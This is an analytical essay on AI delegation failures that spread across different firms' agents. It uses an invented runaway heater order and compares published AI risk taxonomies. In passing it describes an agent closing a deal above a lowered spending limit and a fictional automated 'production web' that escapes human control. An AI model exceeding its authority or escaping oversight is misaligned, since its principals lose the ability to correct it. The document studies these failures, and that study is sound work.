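# AI accidents that begin in one delegation and cascade through other systems

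## What a delegation failure is and how it becomes a cascade

Companies and individuals now give AI systems tasks that they once gave only to staff, contractors or ordinary software, such as buying stock, answering customers and booking travel. A delegation failure occurs when a defect in how a task is handed over leads to harm. Often the harm stays with the person or firm that made the mistake. The failure becomes a cascade when it passes from system to system, as other firms' systems act on what the faulty system did and further systems act on what those did. A missing limit in one company's software can then cause losses at companies that have never dealt with it.

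### Delegation and the three abilities it needs

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people who want something done give responsibility for the task to one or more AI systems. They chose this framing because it treats humans as "the primary seat of agency", so the analysis does not depend on whether an AI system has a point of view. The principal is the person or organisation the system acts for.

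*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a definition of delegation that includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up work. This transfer matters most for AI agents, which plan a step, carry it out, observe the result and repeat. An agent with authority to place orders can commit its owner to pay for them, whereas a spreadsheet can only suggest how much to order.

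Critch and Krueger name three human abilities that successful delegation needs. The first is comprehension, the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. People use it mainly to predict, before deployment, how the system will respond to an instruction, so a comprehension flaw is a wrong prediction. For example, a manager may expect an ordering agent to question an absurd sales figure, as a human buyer would, but the agent treats every figure in its data feed as true.

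Instruction is the ability to tell a system what it should do, through code, training data, typed requests or any other channel. Critch and Krueger expect instructions to fail from time to time whatever the channel. A common flaw is that the principal states the goal but leaves out a limit that a colleague would have assumed without being told. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis funded by the Australian government, that an agent does not know an organisation's standards of conduct unless someone provides them, and even then may struggle to balance them against other instructions.

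Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have not worked, for instance by shutting the system down. Although a shutdown could also be called an instruction, Critch and Krueger treat it separately because its purpose is to override all the other channels. Reid and colleagues illustrate how control can fail. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its access system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start of a negotiation that ran for days, so it misses the correction and closes a deal above the new limit.

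Control over an agent also does not guarantee control over the processes it has already started. Switching off the procurement agent after the sale would leave the contract in place.

### Counting the humans and the systems

Critch and Krueger sort delegations into four types by whether they involve one or multiple human parties and one or multiple AI systems. Each type's name lists the humans first.

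| Cell | Who delegates to what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One principal, one AI system | A shopkeeper uses one agent to reorder stock |
| Single/multi | One principal, several AI systems | A retailer runs separate agents for forecasting, purchasing and delivery |
| Multi/single | Several principals, one AI system | Three hospitals share one scheduling system |
| Multi/multi | Several principals, several AI systems | Buyers' agents and sellers' agents trade in a marketplace |

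Both counts need some judgement. A "single human" can be a whole institution if it is aligned and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that condition. A retailer may be one legal person and still give its purchasing agent conflicting wishes, for example if its finance department wants low stock and its sales department wants full shelves. A firm usually counts as one principal here. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines principals as the people or organisations on whose behalf agents work.

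The number of systems is harder to determine. Critch and Krueger count computing units as several AI systems when they are "operationally separated", meaning that each unit has fast internal links between its sensors, processors and actuators, but only relatively slow links to the other units. This separation is a matter of degree. If a coding agent starts ten copies of itself to work on parts of a program, the customer sees one product, while an engineer looking for the copy that made an error sees ten or more systems. Critch and Krueger accept that both descriptions can be useful, but warn that treating a whole group as one agent hides the work of dividing responsibilities among its members.

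They also argue that a single/single arrangement rarely stays that way once it works well. Outsiders want to share control of a powerful system, and its creators may come to disagree about how to use it, so the number of human stakeholders grows. There may also be more systems, since the creators can sell copies and competitors have reason to reproduce what the system can do.

It is less clear how far this has gone. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents. But a firm can enter the multi/multi cell without deciding to. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends their own agent, two agents with different principals are interacting.

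### An invented example

The following case is invented. A retailer sells electric heaters and normally orders 500 a week from its supplier. It tells an AI purchasing agent never to run out of stock but sets no limit on order size. For months this does no harm. Then an error in the sales data makes demand look 40 times as high as it is, and the agent orders 20,000 heaters.

The supplier's agent registers a large order from a customer that can pay, and buys components to match. Two rival retailers' purchasing agents detect that the supplier's stock is running down, and each raises its order from 500 heaters to 1,500. A lender's agent raises the supplier's credit limit because the order book has grown. These agents all serve different firms, and they all treat the 20,000 heaters as real demand. By the time somebody at the original retailer notices the mistake, the supplier has borrowed to buy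 parts for heaters that nobody wants.

The cascade has three parts. It begins with an initiating flaw, the defect in one delegation without which there would be no cascade. Here that is the missing order limit. The data error is only the trigger. Wrong figures are common in business data, and the flaw had no effect until one arrived. In Critch and Krueger's terms this is an instruction flaw, though a comprehension flaw may well lie behind it, if whoever set up the agent assumed that it would refuse to order an absurd quantity.

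Transmission is the step in which other systems take up the error. In this case, they receive a valid order, in the right format, from a system with authority to place it. Only the inference that shoppers want more heaters is false, so a filter that looks for forged or garbled messages would let the order through.

Tomašev and colleagues give one reason why agents pass errors along. An agent has what they call a zone of indifference, a range of requests that it carries out without scrutiny because none of them breaks a hard rule. A small mismatch with the original intent can then travel the whole length of a long delegation chain. The heater case is somewhat different, because the supplier's agent does not work for the retailer and the supplier has good reason to welcome a big order. But agents with separate principals do not seem to be more careful. In the recorded runs that Shekkizhar and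 colleagues studied, no agent checked a peer's factual claim on its own initiative.

Amplification is what later systems add to the original error. The three retailers together normally order 1,500 heaters a week, but in the week of the error they order 23,000. If the supplier's agent always buys components for 10 per cent more heaters than customers have ordered, it now buys for 25,300 instead of 1,650, a surplus of 23,650. The retailer's mistake accounts directly for 19,500 of these. The other 4,150 come from the rivals' extra orders and the supplier's safety margin, both produced by systems that were following sensible rules. The loan then adds a different kind of damage, because the debt may bankrupt a supplier that could have absorbed the cost of the surplus parts.

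Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation, the agent's owner cannot reverse it alone. The owner has to rely on cooperation, contract disputes or the courts, which all move at human speed, and in the meantime the other side may already be shipping goods or committing its own subcontractors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes more generally that errors tolerable in isolation could compound in networks of agents.

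### Three things that resemble a cascade

Errors also spread within a team of agents that belongs to one owner. Suppose the retailer's forecasting agent produces a wrong figure, its purchasing agent orders on that basis, and its logistics agent rents extra warehouse space. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure, in which each agent accepts the previous agent's error as valid input and the consequences often broaden at each step. Because errors are both passed on and amplified, experiments on such teams can help explain how errors move. But the team has only one principal, the retailer, which has authority over every agent and can pause them all, restore an earlier state or check the final result against the original task. No firm in the heater example has that authority. From here on, "cascade" means a failure that spreads among agents with different principals.

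A common-cause failure can look much like a cascade from outside, but the systems fail together because they share a defect, and none of them passes the failure to another. If the three retailers all used the same faulty sales feed, all three agents might order 40 times too much on the same morning, even if no agent could observe the others. Hammond and colleagues also list error propagation separately from correlated failures. AI makes common-cause failures likely because, as Reid and colleagues observe, a firm can start many copies of an agent from one specification, and every copy carries the same flaw. The two kinds of failure can also combine, because agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes the receiving agent less likely to catch the sending agent's error.

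The hardest case to distinguish from a delegation failure is harm from interaction in which no delegation was flawed. For example, the retailers' pricing agents might each learn from experience that rivals match every price cut and often follow a price rise. Prices then settle well above the competitive level, and shoppers pay more. No agent malfunctioned, and there is no first error to trace. This can happen even when every retailer delegates well. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning every agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

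Where the line falls, however, depends on how much an instruction is expected to specify. A principal who tells an agent to maximise profit without forbidding collusion has arguably left out a limit, just as the heater retailer did. Reid and colleagues attribute such behaviour partly to the gap between what a principal meant and how the agent interprets the task. Anyone who counts every such omission as a flaw will find very few harms that come from interaction alone. A narrower standard counts a delegation as flawed only if it fails the principal's own purposes. This keeps the categories separate, because the price-setting agents serve their owners well and the heater agent does not.

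### Accident, structural harm or something else

Writers on AI risk commonly sort harms by how they come about. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish three kinds of risk:

- Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in a way its principal or maker did not intend.
- Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to do harm.
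- Structural risk comes from the environment and incentives in which people and systems act, and changing the behaviour of one actor would leave it much as it was.

They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. The newer *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the categories of misuse and structural risk. It divides harm that an AI system causes against its developer's intent into misalignment, where the system knowingly causes the harm, and mistakes, where it does not know that its outputs will be harmful.

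Nobody in the heater example meant any harm, so the cascade was not misuse. It may be an accident, because it starts with one system doing something its owner did not intend. It may be a structural harm, in which case the retailer's agent only triggered a slide that market conditions had already made likely. Shah and colleagues would put most harms from failures of multi/multi alignment under this heading. Or it may be a separate kind of failure that requires both a flawed delegation and a set of systems serving different principals, and so exists only in the multi/multi cell. Critch and Krueger do not claim this, but they do argue that multi/multi delegation brings problems that the other three cells leave unaddressed.

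## How published classifications of AI risk would place a cascade

The main published classifications of AI risk have no category for a flaw in one delegation that spreads through other people's systems, but the question each uses to sort harms can be applied to the heater case. Some would class the case as an accident, some would class it as a structural harm, and others would classify the missing order limit separately from the spread that followed. Most of these placements are inferences, because the classifications discuss other examples. The closest case that some of them do classify is the 2010 flash crash, in which trading algorithms owned by many firms drove down the US stock market within minutes.

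### Changing one actor

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish accident, misuse and structural risks partly by where an analyst would intervene. They argue that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse tend to focus on the last step in the causal chain, which is the system that behaved in an unintended way or the person who misused it. For an accident, the usual remedy is then a more careful or more competent engineer. An analyst who takes the structural perspective expects that remedy to make little difference in many cases.

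In the heater case, an investigator who thinks in terms of accidents would first suspect the retailer's agent, which ordered 20,000 heaters that its owner did not want. An engineer would have prevented this by setting an order limit. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of an accident, a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes, so the system that misbehaves also does the damage. In a cascade, the misbehaving system comes first and other systems act before the damage occurs. Just before the supplier got into trouble, the lender's agent raised a credit limit, as the lender wanted, so an investigator who looked only at that step would find nothing to fix.

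A structural explanation would need to show why so many firms were ready to act on one false order. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance. The supplier may accept orders automatically because it would lose business to competitors if it phoned every customer to check. The rivals' agents may react to falling stock within minutes because slower buyers ran short last winter. If such pressures exist, a wrong order from another retailer would have had much the same effect, and a limit at one firm barely lowers the risk. The story alone does not show whether they exist, so the same chain of events could be mainly an accident in one market and mainly structural in another. This is an inference, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not discuss agents that trade with each other.

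One of their historical examples is similar to the supplier's part in the cascade. On a prominent but contested interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to the outbreak of the First World War because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways worked as intended, as did the supplier's and the lender's agents.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use another case to show that what looks like a plain accident can have structural causes. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt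 pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that more and better engineers might have helped, but that reducing the risk also meant changing the pressures they faced.

The missing order limit could have a similar history. Perhaps an earlier agent had a limit that caused the retailer to run out of heaters during a cold spell, and the purchasing team was reprimanded. The initiating flaw would then have its own structural cause inside the retailer. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) makes the related argument that companies that build AI may be structurally predisposed to drift toward failure without negligence or malice, and can do so even if they complete every safety process. However, both this argument and the Uber case concern a single organisation. No other firm's system took up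 the error in the Uber crash, so the case shows how incentives can produce an initiating flaw but not how a flaw spreads.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a harm structural if it comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and if no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. The heater cascade does not meet the second condition, because an order limit is a safety control on one system and would have stopped everything that followed.

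The case looks more like what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, which is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm the system did not know about. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A purchasing agent that does not know a sales feed is broken is in much the same position. But in a footnote, they also say that most harms from failures of multi/multi alignment would be primarily structural. This describes a class of failures rather than any particular case. It fits well when every system serves its owner and the harm comes from how the owners' interests interact, but badly when a failure among many owners' systems begins with one bad delegation.

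Two further conditions in the same classification concern time. The outputs that make up a mistake must follow each other closely enough that the social and technical surroundings stay roughly constant. A structural cause must last long enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. Shah and colleagues list slow structural problems, such as AI systems gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities. If the heater cascade ran its course in one afternoon, it would fit neither condition well. It would be far too fast for a structural harm, but it would also be more than one system's short sequence of outputs, because each agent changes the conditions under which the next one acts.

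Even the line between a mistake and misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm, is not always clear. Shah and colleagues define knowledge broadly, so that an AI system "knows" whatever its model or its training process contains, including things it could not put into words. They contrast this with harm that depends on outside circumstances, such as a joke about death told to a user who turns out to be at a funeral. The broken sales feed is also an outside circumstance. But a large language model has presumably learned enough about shops to infer that one selling 500 heaters a week will not suddenly sell 20,000. Someone who applied the broad definition strictly might therefore call the order misaligned.

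Shah and colleagues expect such overlaps. They say their four areas are "not a categorization" because they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and they advise combining the remedies for each area a scenario touches. For mistakes, the remedies include releasing systems in stages and using shields, which check an action before a system carries it out (an order limit is a simple example). For structural risks, they think society will often need new norms or institutions.

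They then leave structural risks and mistakes out of their research plan. Their reasons are that structural risks are hard for a developer to address and that severe harm from mistakes is unlikely as long as companies keep up ordinary safety engineering. The second reason seems weaker for a cascade than for a single mistake, because the retailer's engineers can test their own agent thoroughly but have no access to the systems that will act on its orders.

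### Accountability for the technology

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, sort harms by accountability. They ask whose actions led to a risk, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. The result is a decision tree modelled on fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure they want to avoid and test one condition after another, so that the branches together cover every possibility. The tree applies only to harm on the scale of a society. The heater case hurts a handful of firms and would not qualify as it stands, so suppose that the supplier makes most of a country's heaters and that its bankruptcy leaves millions of homes cold. The questions then run as follows:

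1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
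5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Critch and Russell put the flash crash under Type 1 because algorithms from a variety of companies produced it together. In the heater cascade, likewise, nobody built the network of agents as a whole. If "the technology" means that network, the answer to the first question is no, and the cascade also belongs under Type 1.

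But "the technology" could equally mean the retailer's purchasing agent. One company is accountable for that agent, and nobody expects a tool for reordering heaters to have a major impact on society, so the cascade would be Type 2 under the second question. *TASRA* gives this reading some support by noting that an impact can be unexpectedly large even when only one team is responsible for the technology. Both placements of the heater case are inferences.

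Critch and Russell's stories about Type 2 do not quite settle how to classify a cascade. In one, a chatbot that gives personal advice does well in a six-month trial and then becomes so popular that more than half of people in their twenties use it. It gives the same advice to whole groups of friends, many of whom leave their jobs or colleges together. As in a cascade with a single originator, one product has a much larger effect than its makers expected. But in the story people, not other systems, pass the effect on, and much of its size comes from the number of users.

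The remedies for Type 2 fit the heater case unevenly for the same reason. Critch and Russell want AI systems to be sensitive to scope, so that a system behaves more cautiously when many copies of it are running. A bot can harmlessly persuade one person to eat lunch in Central Park, but a million copies doing so at once would fill the park. Sensitivity to scope would not have helped the retailer, which ran only one agent. They also propose restricting how much a system may affect things outside its domain, which an order limit does crudely.

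One of their Type 1 stories is closer to the way a cascade spreads. Employers use a freely available algorithm to turn away applicants who seem likely to be arrested. The rejected applicants stay unemployed, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, which treats unemployment as a predictor of property crime, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the algorithm learns from the arrests. The story has both transmission and amplification, because each institution acts on what the others have done and the harm grows with every round. But no single defective handover clearly starts the process, and the employers and the police all rely on one algorithm.

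Type 1 is also a very broad category. Critch and Russell describe it as a hedge in case the other five types are not exhaustive. It covers both the flash crash, which lasted minutes, and their fictional "production web", in which fully automated companies trade with one another for years until people can no longer stop them. Classifying a cascade as Type 1 therefore reveals little about how it works.

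The tree is also hard to apply in practice because it classifies harm by what the technology's creators expected and intended, whereas a delegation failure lies in how somebody hands over a task. The retailer probably bought its agent from a software vendor. If the vendor counts as the creator, the path through the tree may change, because a vendor with thousands of customers might well expect a major impact on society. If it foresaw no serious danger, the harm is Type 3. If its engineers had warned that runaway orders could bring down suppliers and it sold the product anyway, the harm is Type 4. The same accident with the 20,000 heaters can therefore fall under any of four types, depending on what counts as the technology, who counts as its creator and what those people knew.

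*No One to Blame* (2026), an analysis of conditions under which people cannot achieve accountability for AI, suggests that even Critch and Russell's first question is hard to answer. It finds that when teams and levels of management share responsibility, they can dilute it until no single actor is answerable for a bad outcome. AI agents add a newer version of the problem by starting sub-agents of their own, which makes the chain of accountability unstable. Critch and Russell's question requires less, however, because a company can be accountable as a unified group even if nobody inside it can say who should have set the order limit.

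### Systems that work alone and fail together

Critch and Krueger classify delegations by the number of humans and AI systems involved, and the heater cascade falls into two of their categories. It begins with a failure of instruction in a single/single delegation, but most of the damage arises in a multi/multi setting. They do not discuss a case like this, but two of their arguments help to explain it.

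The first is the multiplicity thesis, their name for the way a successful single/single arrangement soon attracts more stakeholders and more systems.

In their second argument, Critch and Krueger imagine a major breakthrough in single/single delegation while multi/multi delegation is still poorly understood. Developers use the breakthrough to release several systems, each serving a different stakeholder. This creates a multi/multi situation, but the research behind each system did not accurately account for how the systems would affect one another, so many errors are likely. In this scenario, progress in serving individual users leads to harm among the users as a group.

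Critch and Krueger separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Research on one person delegating to one system should help explain more complicated arrangements. Deploying the resulting products can have the opposite effect if it creates an arrangement that nobody has studied yet. They call this danger premature proliferation.

This could happen to the supplier's agent in ordinary commerce. Suppose its maker tested it with human buyers, who seldom order 40 times too much and who answer the telephone when something looks odd. The agent reads orders correctly, confirms that customers can pay and buys the right parts. Then the retailers start using agents too. The supplier's agent has not changed, but it is now riskier to rely on because its maker's tests no longer represent its customers.

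Critch and Krueger's argument explains how the cascade spread better than it explains how the cascade began. It starts from a success in single/single delegation, whereas the retailer's delegation was a failure. A better purchasing agent, one that questioned the absurd sales figure, would have prevented this cascade. On their argument, it would also have encouraged more firms to adopt such agents, giving any remaining errors more systems to spread through. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that they do not try to answer.

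Critch and Krueger do not predict whether people will coordinate in time. An optimist can reply that people often do. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which bans chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist can cite the flash crash, which Critch and Krueger attribute to competing parties' use of trading algorithms. They recommend working on the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before society needs the solutions. Their concern is human extinction, so applying the argument to heaters is an inference. Still, separately developed systems do not seem to need to be very powerful to interact in unplanned ways.

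Hammond and colleagues start with several agents already interacting, which is where Critch and Krueger's argument ends. They sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Failure to cooperate is called miscoordination when the agents have the same objective and conflict when their objectives differ. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

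The heater agents have different owners with different goals and do not conspire, so the remaining category is conflict. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among parties with partly shared interests that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one party could have done better without anyone doing worse. Both the retailer and the supplier would have been better off with an order for 500 heaters, so on a literal reading the cascade is a conflict. But Hammond and colleagues link conflict to selfish incentives, whereas here the supplier believed a mistaken order and the two firms were not fighting over anything.

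It fits better under network effects, one of seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues describe as cutting across their three failure modes. They use these factors to cover failures that come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability, rather than from agents competently pursuing their objectives. Network effects include error propagation, which they illustrate with news articles that lose accuracy as a language model repeatedly rewrites them. The heater case is a close but not exact fit, because the figure of 20,000 reaches the supplier intact and the error lies in what the supplier's agent infers from it.

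At least two more factors apply. One is destabilising dynamics, which include feedback loops. A loop could form here if the rivals' extra orders ran the stock down further and prompted still more orders. Another is commitment problems, which include mistaken commitments, such as a binding order that nobody meant to place.

Hammond and colleagues' treatment of the flash crash supports this placement. In a table of case studies, they mark the crash as an example of network effects and destabilising dynamics and assign it no failure mode. Critch and Russell, who classify risks by accountability, file the same event under diffusion of responsibility. The two placements are compatible because one identifies mechanisms and the other the lack of a responsible party.

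Hammond and colleagues, however, exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with only one AI system. An agent without an order limit is one such risk, because it could fill its owner's warehouse with unwanted heaters even if every other firm employed human staff. Hammond and colleagues' classification therefore covers how the error spreads but not how it starts.

### Structure as a kind of cause

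The cascade may be hard to place in one category because the categories are treated as separate. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone draw largely on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work and argue that "structural" is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk. By structural causes they mean incentives that make even competent, well-intentioned people more likely to do something harmful. Their example of an accident with such causes is the Uber crash, which they attribute to bad incentives and some incompetence on the engineers' part.

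If they are right, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. A better question is how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how far a change in incentives would reduce it. They illustrate the practical point by adapting Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche analogy. Many hikers could set off an avalanche, and stopping all of them is probably very hard, so it may be more effective to deal with the steepness of the trails.

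The heater cascade then no longer needs one label. The retailer's failure to set a limit is a case of incompetence, and the supplier's readiness to act on an unchecked order may come from incentives. In the discussion below the post, one of its authors says that when something goes wrong, the reason can be malintent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture. The author sees little use in labeling each case by the reason "mostly" to blame, because it is unclear what "mostly" means.

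How the heater example is classified may depend on which harm is measured. The retailer's mistake directly accounts for 19,500 of the 23,650 surplus heaters, or about 82 per cent, which suggests that the case is mostly an accident. But the supplier might have survived the cost of the parts, and its debt may be what bankrupts it. The lender's agent granted that loan under rules that suited the lender, so someone explaining the bankruptcy may look to the credit market instead of the retailer.

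Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps structural risk as a category and divides it into three parts by how AI systems and social structures affect each other: cases where structural causes come first, cases where AI system causes come first, and harmful feedback loops. Kilian stresses that the three are interrelated. A longer version of the heater story could include all of them. The structural cause is competition over delivery times, which leads the supplier to accept orders automatically. The AI system cause is the runaway order. A feedback loop forms if the rivals, after running short of heaters, tell their agents to buy earlier and in larger amounts the next winter, which makes the market react even more strongly to the next false order.

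Kilian does not discuss such a case, so this too is an inference. If it is correct, an error by one AI system can be the first step in a structural risk. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, by contrast, a harm is non-structural if correcting a single system would have prevented it.

### Blame and the word "accident"

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to much of this vocabulary. Krueger, who co-wrote the delegation framework with Critch, considers the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, like climate change. Krueger argues that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who developed or deployed the technology, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. Misuse is also the wrong word, in Krueger's view, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are just somewhat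 selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger later clarified that he objected mainly to the choice between the two words, more than to either word alone.

Rohin Shah, who later became the lead author of the Google DeepMind classification, replied that the word "accident" often has the opposite effect. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point and conceded that there was a rhetorical argument against presenting risks as structural, but maintained that this was often the more accurate description. Krueger still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them toward less caution.

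Other readers of the post also disagreed about the word "accident". Olivier Coutu pointed out that road safety specialists are giving up the word, which Coutu thinks implies that nobody should take the blame. Steven Byrnes answered that a presidential commission investigated the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and assigned a great deal of blame.

Much of this disagreement comes from two senses of "accident". Zwetsloot and Dafoe count any case where a system behaves in an unintended way, however careless people were. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post says that lawyers use a narrower sense, and lists five grades of fault. People can intend a harm, or know that it will follow as a side effect. They are reckless if they know that it might follow, and negligent if they should have known. The harm is an accident only if nobody could have expected them to know.

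The heater cascade is an accident in the first sense and probably not in the second. Sales data contain errors often enough that whoever set up the agent should have allowed for them, which suggests negligence. If somebody at the retailer had noticed the missing limit and did nothing about it, that would be recklessness.

Calling a cascade an "accident" or "structural" also affects which firms investigators examine. After a plane crash, they may examine the manufacturer under either label, looking at its engineers if the crash is called an accident and at the commercial pressure on those engineers if it is called structural. After the heater cascade, they examine the retailer if it is called an accident. If it is called structural, they examine a supplier, two rivals and a lender, whose systems all did what their owners wanted.

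| Scheme | Sorting question | Placement of the heater cascade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Would changing one actor's behaviour greatly reduce the risk? | Accident if it would; structural if another firm's error would have had the same effect | Inference |
| Shah and colleagues | Did anyone mean harm, and could changing one person or system have prevented it? | A mistake by definition, although it spreads through too many systems to fit well | Inference; the authors place most multi/multi alignment failures under structural risk |
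| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable for creating the technology, and what did they expect? | "Bigger than expected" if the technology is the retailer's agent; diffusion of responsibility if it is the whole network | Inference; the authors place the flash crash under diffusion of responsibility |
| Critch and Krueger | How many humans delegate to how many systems, and which human ability failed? | A single/single instruction flaw with multi/multi consequences | Inference |
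| Hammond and colleagues | Do the agents share objectives, and do people want them to cooperate? | No clear failure mode; network effects and destabilising dynamics as risk factors | Inference; the authors place the flash crash this way |
| Clarke and Whittlestone | How much did incentives contribute to the harm? | Both an accident and a harm with structural causes | Inference; the authors describe the Uber crash this way |
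| Kilian | How do AI systems and social structures affect each other? | Structural, with an AI system cause and possibly a feedback loop | Inference |

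## Three tests for deciding what kind of failure a cascade is

Much of the disagreement over the heater cascade comes from people answering different questions about it. Three questions separate the main positions:

- But-for test: would correcting the first delegation have prevented this harm?
- Risk test: would correcting it have noticeably lowered the chance of such harm?
- One-owner test: could the harm have happened if a single principal had owned every system involved?

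The but-for test is close to the condition that Shah and colleagues set for structural harm, and the risk test is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective. The one-owner test is for finding out whether the harm needs the multi/multi cell that Critch and Krueger describe. In this test, we imagine that one owner has all the systems, but we keep every system in place. If we removed the other systems too, no cascade could happen, and the test would give the same result for every case.

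### Four versions of the heater cascade

The answers depend on details that the original example didn't specify. In the rare-flaw version, one retailer's agent has no order limit and every other firm's agent has one. The retailer happens to be opening new shops, so the supplier has no reason to doubt an order for 20,000 heaters.

The catchable-flaw version differs only in what the supplier knows. The retailer has ordered about 500 heaters a week for six years, and the supplier has every order on file. The supplier could have stopped the cascade by comparing the new order with the old ones.

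In the common-flaw version, 200 retailers use purchasing agents without order limits, and any of those agents could start a cascade when its sales data are wrong.

In the no-flaw version, the cascade starts with a cold week instead of a runaway order. Demand rises by a fifth, and the sales figures are correct. Each retailer's agent orders extra to get stock before its rivals do, the supplier's agent buys parts to match, and the lender's agent extends credit. Then the weather turns mild, orders stop and the supplier cannot repay its loan. Every owner, knowing how the others' agents behave, would give its own agent the same instructions again. Even the supplier would, because the risk it took usually makes money. If a delegation is flawed only when it fails the principal's own purposes, none of these delegations was flawed.

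In the rare-flaw version, an order limit would have prevented the bankruptcy and removed the only likely source of another. The one-owner test gives a less clear result. Suppose one company owned all three retail chains and the supplier. The chains would have no reason to compete for stock, so they would order 21,000 heaters in the week of the error instead of 23,000. With its usual 10 per cent margin, the factory would still buy parts for 23,100 heaters, which is 21,450 more than normal. The surplus with separate owners was 23,650, so about nine-tenths of it could have arisen inside one company. But that company could have cancelled its own order as soon as somebody noticed the mistake.

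| Version | But-for test | Risk test | One-owner test | Description that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare flaw | Yes, an order limit would have prevented the harm | Yes, no other likely source remains | Yes, for about nine-tenths of the surplus | Accident |
| Catchable flaw | Yes, but so would a check by the supplier | Yes, though the supplier's check also covers its other customers | Yes, for about nine-tenths of the surplus | Accident with more than one firm at fault |
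| Common flaw | Usually yes, unless another false order was about to arrive | No, 199 other sources remain | Yes, but one head office could correct all 200 agents | Accidental event, arguably structural risk |
| No flaw | No, there is nothing to correct | No | No, a company does not compete with itself for stock | Structural harm that needs several principals |

### One bankruptcy and a year's risk

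In the common-flaw version, an event and a risk can deserve different labels. If each of the 200 delegations has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of starting a cascade, the chance that none does so in a year is 0.99 to the power of 200, or 13.4 per cent. The chance of at least one cascade is therefore 86.6 per cent. If one retailer perfects its delegation, that chance falls to 86.5 per cent.

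If all 200 retailers stay as they were but the receiving systems stop nine triggers in ten, each delegation's yearly chance of starting a cascade falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one cascade in a year falls to about 18 per cent. Without that protection, 180 of the 200 retailers would have to delegate perfectly to get the same result.

Suppose that in March one retailer's agent places a false order and a supplier goes bankrupt. An order limit at that retailer would have prevented the bankruptcy, so the bankruptcy passes the but-for test for an accident. But the same limit would have lowered the year's risk by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. Both statements can be true because the first is about a particular event and the second is about a class of events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, likewise distinguishes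 actual causality ("the car's faulty brakes caused the accident") from type causality ("smoking causes lung cancer").

The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on how the risk is spread. Even in a market with hundreds of flawed delegations, most of the risk can come from one. If one very large retailer has a 50 per cent chance of starting a cascade and the other 199 have a 0.1 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one cascade is 59 per cent, and correcting the large retailer alone lowers it to 18 per cent.

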